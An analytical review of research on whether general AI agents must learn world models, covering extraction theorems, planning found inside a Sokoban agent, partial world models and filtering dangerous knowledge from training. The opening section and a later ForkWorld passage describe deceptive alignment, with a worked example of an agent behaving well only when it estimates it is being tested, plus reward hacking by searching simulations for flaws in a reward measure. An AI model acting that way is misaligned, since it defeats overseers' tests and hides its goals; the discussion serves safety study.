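*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) argues that accurate world models make several known problems with AI agents more serious. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. In deceptive alignment, an agent behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Parmar points out that deceptive alignment requires the agent to model its own training and testing, and that a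 world model could let it do so. The agent could estimate the chance that it was being tested, behave well if that chance was above some threshold, and otherwise pursue its own goal.

Suppose an agent would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it could gain by misbehaving. It should then behave well whenever the chance that it is being tested is above a threshold of 10%. Suppose also that its overseers test it one time in five. If it cannot tell tests from real use, it always sees a 20% chance of a test and always behaves well. If it can tell them apart perfectly, it behaves well in the tests and misbehaves the rest of the time. Its overseers would see the same test results in both cases.

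Parmar makes a similar point about reward hacking. A robot with a world model can use simulation to search for flaws in its reward measure. It might find a sequence of movements that scores highly without finishing the job, and its supervisors would see nothing until it made those movements.

The worried view has a weaker case on goal misgeneralisation. Parmar suggests that an agent's model might learn to predict things that merely accompany reward, such as the lighting in the room, and the agent might then pursue them. But a more accurate model might correct that flaw. Accuracy makes the problem worse only if the agent already has the wrong goal, because the agent then pursues it more effectively.

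Parmar's experiments test attacks that corrupt a model's inputs, so the argument about deception rests on reasoning and on other people's research. That argument is about agents whose developers gave them a world model, and the theorem would extend it to general agents whose developers did not. But Parmar lists three conditions for this kind of deception: a model that can represent the evaluators, the ability to act on what it predicts, and a goal that deception would serve. The theorem mainly concerns the first condition, and it does not show that a capable agent will have such a goal.

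### Must the model cover the dangerous facts?

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which must be stronger for the conclusion to follow. The dangerous facts must belong to the part of the environment that the agent has to model, not just to the environment. Lu and colleagues observe that an agent in a complex environment often succeeds with a completely wrong model of whatever its tasks do not depend on. An agent that schedules meetings for a research institute has to learn something about the people who approve its plans. But it could probably do the job for years without learning how to grow a dangerous virus, even if the scientists whose meetings it arranges grow one every day.

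## The sceptical view, and whether model-free routes are ruled out

The hopeful view, in which overseers read the recovered model, and the worried view, in which the agent misuses it, both assume that the agent has this model. A sceptic can accept the proof and still object to this assumption. The theorem shows that an outsider could work out a model of the environment from the agent's choices, but it doesn't follow that the agent stores such a model, consults it or plans with it. Similarly, someone who understands how trees grow can work out a century of rainfall from an old tree's rings, even though the tree doesn't use the rings to predict rainfall.

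Richens and colleagues accept this much, and describe learning a competent policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They and the sceptics disagree about how much that matters.

### Information without a mechanism

A very simple agent can have information about its environment without making any predictions. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent's policy is a list with one action for each state. There are 5²⁰ possible lists, or about 95 trillion. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* shows that, to an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, every list is equally likely to be the best one for a given reward. This is because relabelling the actions turns an environment where one list is best into an environment where another is. Learning which list is best therefore cuts the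 possibilities by a factor of 95 trillion, which amounts to about 46 bits of information about the environment. Writing the list down also takes about 46 bits, so the whole list is information about the environment. But the agent predicts nothing when it uses the list, because it only looks up its current state and takes the action listed there.

An agent that accepts goals needs a longer list, but an engineer could still build one that passes the extraction procedure. With ten attempts per test, the procedure uses at most 11 goals for each of the environment's 2,000 transitions, or 22,000 goals in all. The engineer stores the correct opening action for each goal. After that action the agent can move at random, because it has no time limit. Cifuentes observes that to meet such goals an agent need only understand the arithmetic for deciding which alternative is more likely, and here the engineer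 has done that arithmetic in advance. The agent is a table of 22,000 answers attached to a random-number generator, and it does no planning. Yet it has a failure rate of zero on every goal in the test, and an outsider could recover a model of the whole environment from it.

This table does implicitly contain a model, though. The engineer could save space by storing only the r at which the answers for each transition switch. These 2,000 whole numbers, divided by ten, are estimates of the transition probabilities, so the compressed table is a world model. But the agent can't use it for other goals. It would have no entry for getting through the stiff door before a guard comes back, whereas an agent that could calculate with the same numbers could work out its chances.

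The distinction matters more for the worried view than for the hopeful one. Overseers who recover a model need only the information, because they can do their own planning with it. A criminal who wanted to extract a dangerous fact would also need only the information. But an agent needs a mechanism for using what it has learned for a new purpose.

Tables also quickly become impractical. An online essay, *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), points out that no finite set of tests can distinguish a program that calculates its answers from one that looks them up, but that the program's length can. A program that calculates stays the same length however many questions a tester asks, whereas a table needs an entry for each. Even with the best possible compression, a table of a million questions with a million different answers would need about 42 million bits, or 5 megabytes, so a shorter program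 that answered them all correctly could not be a table. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no physical agent could store an answer to each one, so an agent competent at all of them would have to be calculating something.

A program that does not just look up its answers need not be calculating with a world model. One commenter on the essay said that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and the essay's method cannot show what a program does instead of looking up its answers. The either-or goals in the proof are also poorly suited to detecting a lookup table, because each has only two possible answers and, as the essay notes, tables are smaller when many questions share an answer.

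### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, the theorem's best-known predecessor, has a more serious version of this problem. Its title states its conclusion: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable condition, as a thermostat does for a room. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed rule as a model because the regulator's actions correspond to the states it responds to. By this standard, a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm is a crude model of the room, one that reduces many temperatures to two conditions.

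A policy that never varies can therefore satisfy the theorem, because its copy of the world has only one condition. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem covers only those good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Researchers in artificial life, who study simple simulated creatures and robots, have produced many that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

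Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, but they change what counts as a model. In their version, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. These beliefs may be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which succeeds at holding a door open. Since a doorstop has only one internal state, the observer can credit it with only one belief, roughly that things are as they should be and will stay that way. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, citing the doorstop as a counterexample.

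The 2025 theorem does not have this weakness. An agent that ignored its goals and always opened with the same action would completely fail the either-or tests when r was at one end of its range. The model that an outsider recovers from a competent agent therefore can't be trivial, but the outsider still constructs it.

### Behaviour and structure

Researchers who study the foundations of agency distinguish what a system does from how it is organised. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) defines agent behaviour as making events go a certain way instead of how they would have gone by default. Agent structure means having particular working parts.

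Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a proof that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes very likely contains a world model and a search process. Each would have to be a distinct part that interacts with the rest of the system only in limited ways. The search process would take in a goal and return a plan, and the world model would take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem "zero credit" as a solution because it concerns only behaviour, and the 2025 theorem would get none by the same standard. Wentworth also rules out solutions that assume an environment with no hidden state, as the original version of the 2025 theorem does.

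The structural claim may be false. A commenter on Wentworth's article described an agent that plans well but never settles on a model. It starts with a rough plan and draws a batch of possible world models at random. It scores each on how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan to work better in the high-scoring ones, then discards the batch and starts again. Eventually it should reach the same plan as an agent that built its model first, but its memory would never contain a world model that represented its overall view. The method needs more computation, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient agents must keep their modelling and planning separate. Such a proof would give overseers some idea of what to look for inside an agent, which the 2025 theorem does not.

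### What "model-free" can mean

Whether Richens and colleagues are right that there is "no model-free path" to general agents depends on which of three things "model-free" describes.

The term "model-free" usually describes a training method, as in Zhu's introduction to the subject. The theorem does not rule out model-free training, because it covers agents trained in any way.

"Model-free" can also describe the finished agent's architecture: no part of the agent makes predictions, and the agent never consults any. The theorem doesn't rule this out either, as the table of 22,000 answers shows. Richens and colleagues point out that people often handle new tasks with quick rules of thumb and don't always need to plan deliberately.

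The theorem does rule out a policy that is model-free in its information content, meaning one from which nobody could recover the environment's transition probabilities. This result applies only to agents that are competent at deep goals involving every transition.

The slogan is therefore true of information, but it is a weaker argument against model-free methods than Richens and colleagues suggest, because these methods also spare developers from deciding in advance what the model should represent. Google's RT-2, for example, started as a model trained on a huge number of images and texts, which its developers then adapted using demonstrations of robots at work. It already had a good deal of general knowledge when its robot training began, and nobody had to list the states a kitchen could be in. A developer who builds an explicit model has to make such choices, and bad ones make the agent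 perform worse.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. At the time, engineers often gave machines hand-written descriptions of their surroundings. Brooks thought these were ineffective and unnecessary, and that intelligent behaviour could come from a continuous loop of sensing and acting. For example, a robot that can see a door doesn't need a stored description of where the door is. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* notes that Brooks's argument leaves open whether successful systems rely on implicit models. If he was objecting only to descriptions that engineers write by hand, the theorem is not evidence against his view.

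The two conflict over agents that must commit to a choice before they can explore. Some goals allow unlimited time for every sub-goal, such as cleaning the kitchen eventually, then the living room, then returning to the charger. In the environments the theorem covers, every state is reachable from every other, so a robot that moves at random will eventually achieve such a goal, however many rooms it includes. The robot would be optimal for very deep goals without knowing anything about its environment, so depth alone doesn't force an agent to learn a model. The either-or goals force it to learn one because the robot has to choose an alternative before it has pushed the door even once, and it cannot switch afterwards.

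Few real tasks allow unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that the theorem for partly hidden environments might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick. The stiff door suggests how. After a successful push, the robot has to come back from the next room before it can try again, but after a failed push it may still be at the door. A robot in a hurry would therefore lean towards the alternative with fewer successes. It would switch too early as r increased, and the outsider would underestimate P. But the robot would need to know about routes as well as doors, so time pressure could make an agent's knowledge both harder to recover and more necessary.

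### Evidence from inside trained agents

Only experiments can show whether real agents use world models. The most detailed evidence comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether an agent that plays Sokoban plans internally. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Because some pushes can't be undone, Sokoban also breaks the theorem's assumption that every state is reachable from every other. The researchers trained the agent by trial and reward on 250 million moves, without giving it a model of the game or training it to predict anything. Its neural network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and does three rounds of computation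 before each move.

The researchers first checked whether those numbers contained information about the agent's future moves. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that add up weighted inputs. The probes used only the numbers for a given square to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. A probe with only 160 weights is too simple to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that read the network did far better than probes that read only the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out much of its route.

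Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like plans, with connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes replaced a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, its plans became more accurate, as they would if it were using the extra time to search.

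Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans caused the moves. They designed puzzles with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They then altered the numbers in the network to represent the longer solution and counted how often the agent followed it. They used 200 puzzles in which the agent had two possible routes and 200 in which a box did.

| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random changes | Box takes the long route | Same, with random changes |
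|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is good evidence for a mechanism. The agent forms plans, improves them and acts on them, although nobody trained it to plan. But the probes found only what the agent expected to do and where the boxes would go as a result, not a general model that also covered moves it didn't intend to make. The game and the network were also both laid out as grids, which made it easier to guess where a plan might be. The researchers found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they do not claim that model-free agents in general learn to plan.

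Developers can't assume that a model-free training method will produce a model-free agent. Ordinary training by trial and reward can produce an agent that plans, and if the agent is general enough, its policy will encode a world model that nobody designed. Its developers might not know what the model covers or where in the network to find it. Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban plans because they had guessed correctly which two concepts to look for. Finding the plans let them change what the agent did next, but the extraction procedure doesn't give overseers that control.

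Evidence from other systems is more mixed. Researchers found that networks trained on the board game Othello internally represent the state of the board. Richens and colleagues distinguish this from a world model in their sense, because a representation of the present state does not predict how an action would change it. Behavioural tests also suggest that such networks' models may be less robust than the work on their internals implies. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) argues that these tests can't settle the question by themselves, because a system might have a good model and fail to use it during the test. Anyone who claims that a system has no robust model should therefore look inside it or explain why the test brought out everything the system could do.

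The extraction procedure has the same limitation. Suppose a robot has learned that the door opens on 30% of pushes but is bad at working out the odds of getting four successes in ten pushes. Its choices would imply the wrong probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can therefore underestimate what an agent has learned, and that probes might succeed where it fails. But people choose what a probe should detect and train it on labelled examples, so some of the knowledge may be in the probe instead of the agent. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes small and comparing them with probes given only the board.

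### Agents with short horizons

The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, so a developer who wants to avoid a general world model could try to build systems that pursue only immediate results. Such systems would also have no reason to take a harmless-looking step now in order to do something harmful later.

A myopic agent may still have learned transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved only that its choices need not reveal any of them. A developer might take a network already trained on much of the internet and train it to pursue only immediate goals. The resulting agent could have an excellent world model that its choices did not reveal. For overseers, this could be worse than a long-horizon agent, because they would face the same dangerous knowledge without a theorem to help them recover it.

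Whether a system is myopic also depends on what counts as a step. In the theorem, a step is one action, and developers decide what an action is. For a robot it might be a single push, but for a language model it might be a whole computer program or business plan. A system that wrote one plan and stopped would count as myopic, even if people then spent a year carrying the plan out.

A myopic robot and a manager who gives it one instruction at a time may together do very well at long tasks, but the manager has to know which instructions are worth giving. If a second AI system replaces the manager, the pair is an agent with a long horizon, and the theorem applies to it. A short horizon may still be a useful safeguard when a person does the planning, but it protects less when developers put the myopic system inside a larger one that plans.

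### Limits on what an agent can learn

If general competence requires an accurate world model, no training method can reliably produce a generally competent agent for an environment that is too hard to model. Richens and colleagues point out that the real world is complicated, unpredictable and open to outside influences, and that data about it is limited. They conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and possibly much harder.

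The error bound gives a rough estimate of this limit. Suppose a robot has seen 100 pushes at a door that opens about half the time, and has no other information about the door. Its estimate of P, the chance that a push opens the door, will typically be wrong by about 0.05. If an agent were perfect for goals of depth 201, P could be worked out from its choices to within 0.05, and more precisely at greater depths. So unless the robot watched more pushes, nobody could rely on it to be perfect much beyond depth 201, or to achieve even half of the best possible success rate much beyond depth 401.

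An agent can get more data by acting, but only as fast as it can try things and see what happens. This is some reassurance to people who fear that an AI system could master the world by thought alone. A faster computer would not help a robot that has pushed a door too few times to learn how often it opens. But in an environment that people can simulate accurately, an agent could practise millions of times a day.

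The limit is also relative to the best possible agent, which may be far better than any person. Suppose a perfect agent would succeed at a task 90% of the time and human experts succeed 20% of the time. An AI agent that succeeded 45% of the time would have a failure rate δ of one half, because it would succeed half as often as the perfect agent. That is poor by the theorem's standard, but the AI agent would still succeed more than twice as often as the experts, and it might accurately model only the part of the environment that the task depends on.

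## How much of the world must a general agent model?

An agent that models only what its tasks depend on could remain ignorant of a great deal, perhaps including facts that are safer for it not to know. The necessity theorem seems to allow for such an agent. Its error bound covers every transition in the environment, but only for an agent that is competent at goals involving all of them, and the bound is very loose for some transitions.

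### Rare events

Suppose a security door should always be locked, but its lock sometimes fails, so that one push in a thousand opens it. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101 has a policy that determines this probability to within

√( 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / (100 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.0047.

The error bound is nearly five times the probability, so estimates of 0 and 0.005 would both satisfy it. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth about 222,000. For a door that opens half the time, a depth of about 220 would be enough.

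This is because the either-or test allows 50 attempts at a depth of 101, and there is a 95% chance that the security door stays shut every time. A competent agent should therefore always bet on the lower number of successes, and an agent that believed the lock never failed would make the same bets. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that have limited horizons or sometimes fail need only "relatively sparse world models" covering the more common transitions.

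This shows only that the theorem does not require the agent to know about the faulty lock. The agent might still have read about it in a maintenance report.

The error bound also understates how much an agent must know to be fully competent. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to a certain depth, including goals that offer a choice between two options that are both unlikely to succeed. Suppose the agent can either try to get through the security door on a single push, which has a 0.001 chance of success, or try to open an ordinary door 11 times in a row, which has a chance of about 0.0005 if the door opens half of the time. The failure rate is relative to the best possible chance, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to choose the security door, although it will almost certainly fail either way. An agent that thought the security door's lock never failed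 would choose the ordinary door, and the goal has a depth of only 23. Few people would set a robot such a goal, but what an agent needs to know about rare events depends on whether its goals include choices like this.

The looseness of the bound also offers little protection against dangerous knowledge. A transition probability is the chance that an action works when someone takes it, however rarely anyone does. If a recipe for a poison works nine times out of ten, the bound at the same depth and failure rate as before is about 0.045, so an agent competent at the relevant goals would have to know that the recipe works. An agent can remain ignorant of the recipe only if its goals do not involve poison.

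### Events that nobody can undo

Many dangerous facts are about irreversible events, such as releasing a virus, killing somebody or deleting the only copy of a file. The theorem doesn't cover such events because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

The proof needs that assumption because its test relies on repeated attempts. If a successful attempt ends the experiment for good, no goal can require three successes in ten attempts, and the test cannot measure the probability by counting successes.

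An outsider might still learn something from a single attempt by offering the agent a choice between one try at the irreversible act and a bet on an ordinary door whose odds the outsider already knows. Varying the bet until the agent switches would put bounds on the unknown probability. This would be a different proof and would require the agent to be competent at different goals. The later results on partial world models keep the original assumption.

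The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible events, but this is no reason to expect agents to be ignorant of them. A competent agent often has a reason to learn about them. A delivery robot, for example, needs to know which stairs it could fall down, because a fall could end its deliveries. But it needs to know only about the accidents that could end its own task. It can avoid a locked laboratory without knowing what would happen if somebody opened the freezer inside.

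### Certifying a model one transition at a time

No ordinary agent is equally good at everything, and Lu and colleagues show that an imperfect deterministic agent without memory cannot keep to a fixed failure rate at every goal depth. Suppose such an agent falls 5% short of the best possible chance of success on one goal. A longer goal could require it to achieve the first goal repeatedly, returning to the start each time. After 14 rounds, its chance of success would be less than half of the best possible (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and after 45 rounds less than a tenth.

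Lu and colleagues therefore ask which transitions an agent must have modelled accurately, given what it is good at. They use a variant of the either-or test in which the agent chooses between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1. With 10 attempts at a door that opens 30% of the time, an optimal agent chooses three successes over two, and three over four. Those choices show that the probability is between 3/11 and 4/11, or about 0.27 and 0.36.

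If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, the error of the estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, which is faster than in the original theorem. The second term does not depend on the number of attempts. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of one half, it leaves a possible error of about 0.03.

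The agent now has to be competent only at goals about the transition in question. Competence with the stiff door would then imply an accurate model of that door, but would imply nothing about the agent's model of the laboratory freezer.

The procedure certifies a transition by checking that the true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so it needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from a simulator or recorded data. Overseers could use the method to check whether an agent knows a fact they already know. A failed check would not show that the agent is ignorant of the probability, because it might know the probability and plan badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail the check.

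They also proved that an outsider cannot tell from behaviour alone what the agent believes about the rest. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, an outsider can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. Suppose a robot keeps waiting for a lift that has broken down. An outsider who assumed the robot was competent would conclude that the lift works. The robot might believe that too, or it might know about the breakdown and be bad at planning a route by the stairs.

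#### The grid and maze experiments

Lu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents each planned with their own model, estimated from a random walk of 4,000 steps. For transitions that an agent had never seen, its model assigned equal probability to every outcome. The table gives the share of transitions that passed.

| Failure rate allowed | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
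|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Even at the most lenient standard, a large share of the environment's transitions failed. For those that passed at a failure rate of 0.01 and 100 attempts, the new bound on the error was about 0.007, against about 0.056 from the original theorem. Part of that difference arises because the new bound counts attempts, while the original counts sub-goals. One hundred attempts correspond to a goal of depth 201, where the original bound would be about 0.04.

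The researchers measured errors only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the experiment provides no evidence about rare events. A further test, based on an Atari game with 100 states, fits the theory less well. At the strictest standard, the average error rose from 0.028 with 10 attempts to 0.053 with 100, where the new bound is below 0.01.

A larger experiment used a maze with 625 states and agents whose models came from random walks of 30,000 steps. The researchers put a key and a door where the transitions had passed certification, and a pen and paper where they had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it walked into walls and got stuck in loops.

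The maze shows that an agent can do one long task well while its model is badly wrong elsewhere, but not that training on a task produces this pattern. The gaps in these agents' models depended on where their random walks went, and the researchers chose the tasks afterwards. An agent that had practised fetching the key might have learned either more or less about the rest of the maze than these agents did.

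### Modelling only the useful actions

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Richens, reached a similar result from a different direction in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They start from affordances, which are combinations of a state and an action in which the action is likely to do what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is on the other side of the room.

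According to one theorem, an agent competent at long tasks made up of affordances has a policy that encodes a model of those actions. The theorem holds even if the agent occasionally falls short of the required standard. Suppose an agent comes within 10 percentage points of the best possible chance of success on at least 99% of tasks of depth 100. The typical scale of the error in the recovered model is then about 0.055, and the chance that the error for a given transition exceeds about 0.105 is less than 1 in 2,000. This calculation assumes that falling short on one task doesn't make falling short on another more likely. The theorem gives no guarantee for actions that are not affordances.

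An agent that plans has good reason to ignore most of the actions available to it. Suppose a task requires a particular sequence of five actions, with ten available at each step. A random search would take 100,000 tries on average, or 243 if the agent considered only the three actions that are ever useful. The difference grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The experiments used a language model to predict what a simulated robot arm would do to blocks on a table. With three blocks, a search that considered every action found no rewarding state within its limit of four simulations. A search that considered only the actions the language model identified as possible found one after 2.75 simulations on average. With five blocks, the narrower search earned about twice as much reward when the robot carried out its plans. Each comparison rests on only four runs.

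These experiments restricted the planner's queries but left the information in the language model unchanged. The same language model made the predictions in both cases, and it had been trained on a huge amount of text about much more than blocks. An agent can therefore use a partial world model even when the system supplying it contains much wider knowledge. For safety, this partial model offers only weak protection, because a different query could draw out the rest of that knowledge.

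A planner that leaves out a necessary action also fails every time. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try the actions it would normally ignore, and prove that this adds little computation compared with the amount that could be saved. A developer who wanted a more general agent would have the same reason to keep a fuller model available for unusual tasks.

### What an agent must remember

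The original theorem concerns one environment whose workings never change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that could be in any of several environments and must work out which from its own experience. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that performs nearly optimally in both must reach that state with different memories in each. If the same actions work in both, the agent need not tell them apart, even if they differ in other ways.

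The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent's goal specifies which branch to take. In one version the controls for "up" and "down" work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent can't tell from the corridor which version it is in, but it can try a branch and come back.

Agents without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time. Always choosing one branch would have succeeded 50% of the time, but the contradictory lessons from the two versions kept these agents from committing to a branch. Three kinds of agent with some memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and an agent that was told the version always succeeded. A simple classifier trained to identify the version from each agent's internal state did no better than chance on the first visit to the fork. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory,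 but still no better than chance for those without.

The result bears on whether an agent needs to know that it is being tested. A test and real use can be two versions of the same environment. If the best actions for the agent's goal are the same in both, it can be fully competent without remembering which one it is in. But if it has a goal that its overseers would stop it from pursuing once they noticed, the best actions would differ between the two, and the agent would have to tell them apart to do nearly as well as possible at that goal.

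Developers can reduce an agent's need to know whether a situation is real, but perhaps not eliminate it. For example, an agent that works for an ambulance service should send out a crew in an emergency but not in a drill. It therefore has a legitimate reason to learn the signs of a drill, some of which may also be signs of a safety test.

Yamin and colleagues also describe when an agent's memory must contain a fuller model. If the memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would do at a sufficiently varied set of one-step goals, an outsider can use it to reconstruct how the environment responds to actions nearby. In ForkWorld, a decoder reading one agent's memory predicted the next state at the fork with a 17% error rate, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. The reconstruction is only as detailed as the goals, so an agent whose goals make coarse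 distinctions needs only a coarse model.

### Why a changing world demands more

An agent also has to cope with changes to its environment, which requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a light beside a lift is on when the lift is working and off when it isn't. A robot trying to reach another floor can do well by knowing that the two go together. But if somebody replaces the light with one that is always on, the robot may wait for a broken lift unless it knows that the lift's condition controlled the old light, and not the reverse.

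*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes which things affect which and how strongly. Their 2025 paper with colleagues adds that a causal model is more than an agent needs to achieve new goals in an unchanged environment. Transition probabilities can predict the next state perfectly without revealing which parts of that state caused the others.

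In the proof, an outsider tells the agent that one of two changes to its environment has occurred, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. As q rises, the agent's best decision switches at some value of q. That value gives an equation for the probabilities in the environment, and enough such equations determine the whole causal model. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

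Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them to find out what has changed, so to make good decisions straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge, and much of it might also help someone who wanted to make people ill.

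This is the best theoretical reason to expect general agents to know more than their usual tasks require. A robot could work for years without using what it knows about fires, but it needs that knowledge when one breaks out. Developers want agents that can handle surprises, so they have a reason to train them on a much wider range of situations than they expect the agents to face.

The causal theorem requires an agent to model only the things that affect how well it does, directly or through other things. An imperfect agent can miss weak causes. The theorem also assumes the agent can adapt to changes in every relevant part of the environment, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. An online essay, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, adds that the agent in the proof is told of each change directly, whereas a real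 agent has to discover changes through its senses.

The original result also applied only to decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents that change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves about and uses tools.

How much an agent must know under the causal theorem depends heavily on how finely we divide the world into variables. A disease outbreak could close the building where a robot works, so a robot that had to cope with every change might need to know how an outbreak affects deliveries. If "outbreak" is a single variable, the robot needs to know its causes and effects only at that level. It could know that laboratory accidents sometimes lead to outbreaks without knowing how to grow the virus. If the variables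 included each step of the laboratory's work, the robot could need much more dangerous knowledge to cope with a change to any of them.

### When ignorance and generality are compatible

These results allow a general agent to be ignorant of a fact if the fact doesn't affect which actions are best for the goals the agent must achieve, or affects this so little that the agent still meets its required standard. This must remain true after any change in the world under which the agent has to keep achieving those goals. An agent that stops and asks for help when something unusual happens could therefore be ignorant of more facts than an agent that has to carry on alone.

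Limiting what an agent can observe may reduce how much of the world it must model, but only if its goals are limited too. Cifuentes gives the extreme case of an environment where every state looks the same. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes could then be optimal without knowing any transition probability.

The theorems on partial models treat each transition probability as a separate number, so an agent can be right about one and completely wrong about the next. Real facts are connected, as in Yudkowsky's example of the basement, so an agent that knew enough chemistry might work out a recipe that nobody had taught it. In practice, then, an agent stays ignorant of a fact only if it cannot reconstruct that fact from what it has to know, a further condition that the theorems leave out.

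The three kinds of dangerous fact differ in how easily they meet these conditions. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is the easiest to leave out of an agent that schedules meetings or drives a lorry, because the work never depends on it, but it is much harder to leave out of an agent that designs vaccines. An agent may not need to know when somebody is testing it if tests and real use call for the same behaviour. Knowledge of the agent's overseers is the hardest to avoid if the agent needs their approval, although a coarse model of their decisions may be enough.

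An agent that must achieve any goal a user might set must know everything that matters to those goals. But developers do not want an agent to be good at every goal. If it is supposed to be unable to make a weapon, not knowing the relevant facts is a problem only for legitimate work that also needs them, such as designing vaccines.

An agent can fail at a goal, however, even if it has the knowledge to achieve it. An agent that refuses every request about weapons has a failure rate of 1 on those goals, so the theorem no longer requires it to have any knowledge of them, but it may still have learned a great deal about them from its training data. The theorems establish what knowledge an agent needs to succeed. Only experiments on withholding knowledge can show whether a developer has kept it from learning more than that.

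## Can dangerous facts be withheld from real systems?

If a general agent needs to model only what its goals depend on, removing a subject from its training should make it worse at tasks that involve the subject and leave it almost as good at everything else. Removal would not withhold facts that the agent can work out from the remaining training data or look up while working.

Most experiments on this use language models and do not test the theorem directly. Their exam questions measure what a model knows, not whether it can achieve a long series of sub-goals. But the experiments do measure how closely dangerous facts are connected to everything else, which the theorems on partial world models leave out.

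### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that knew little about biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the most strongly filtered model, they first discarded the 8% to 9% of documents that contained several terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen".

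The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

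The theory predicts this result for a subject that few other tasks depend on. But the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it got about half of the original questions right, so the experiment does not show how cleanly a developer could remove expert knowledge.

Withholding a subject should harm a model's performance more on closely related subjects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on text from which the most medical fifth had been removed. They also actively suppressed medicine in some models by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much each treatment raised the largest model's error on exam questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered text.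 The error is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

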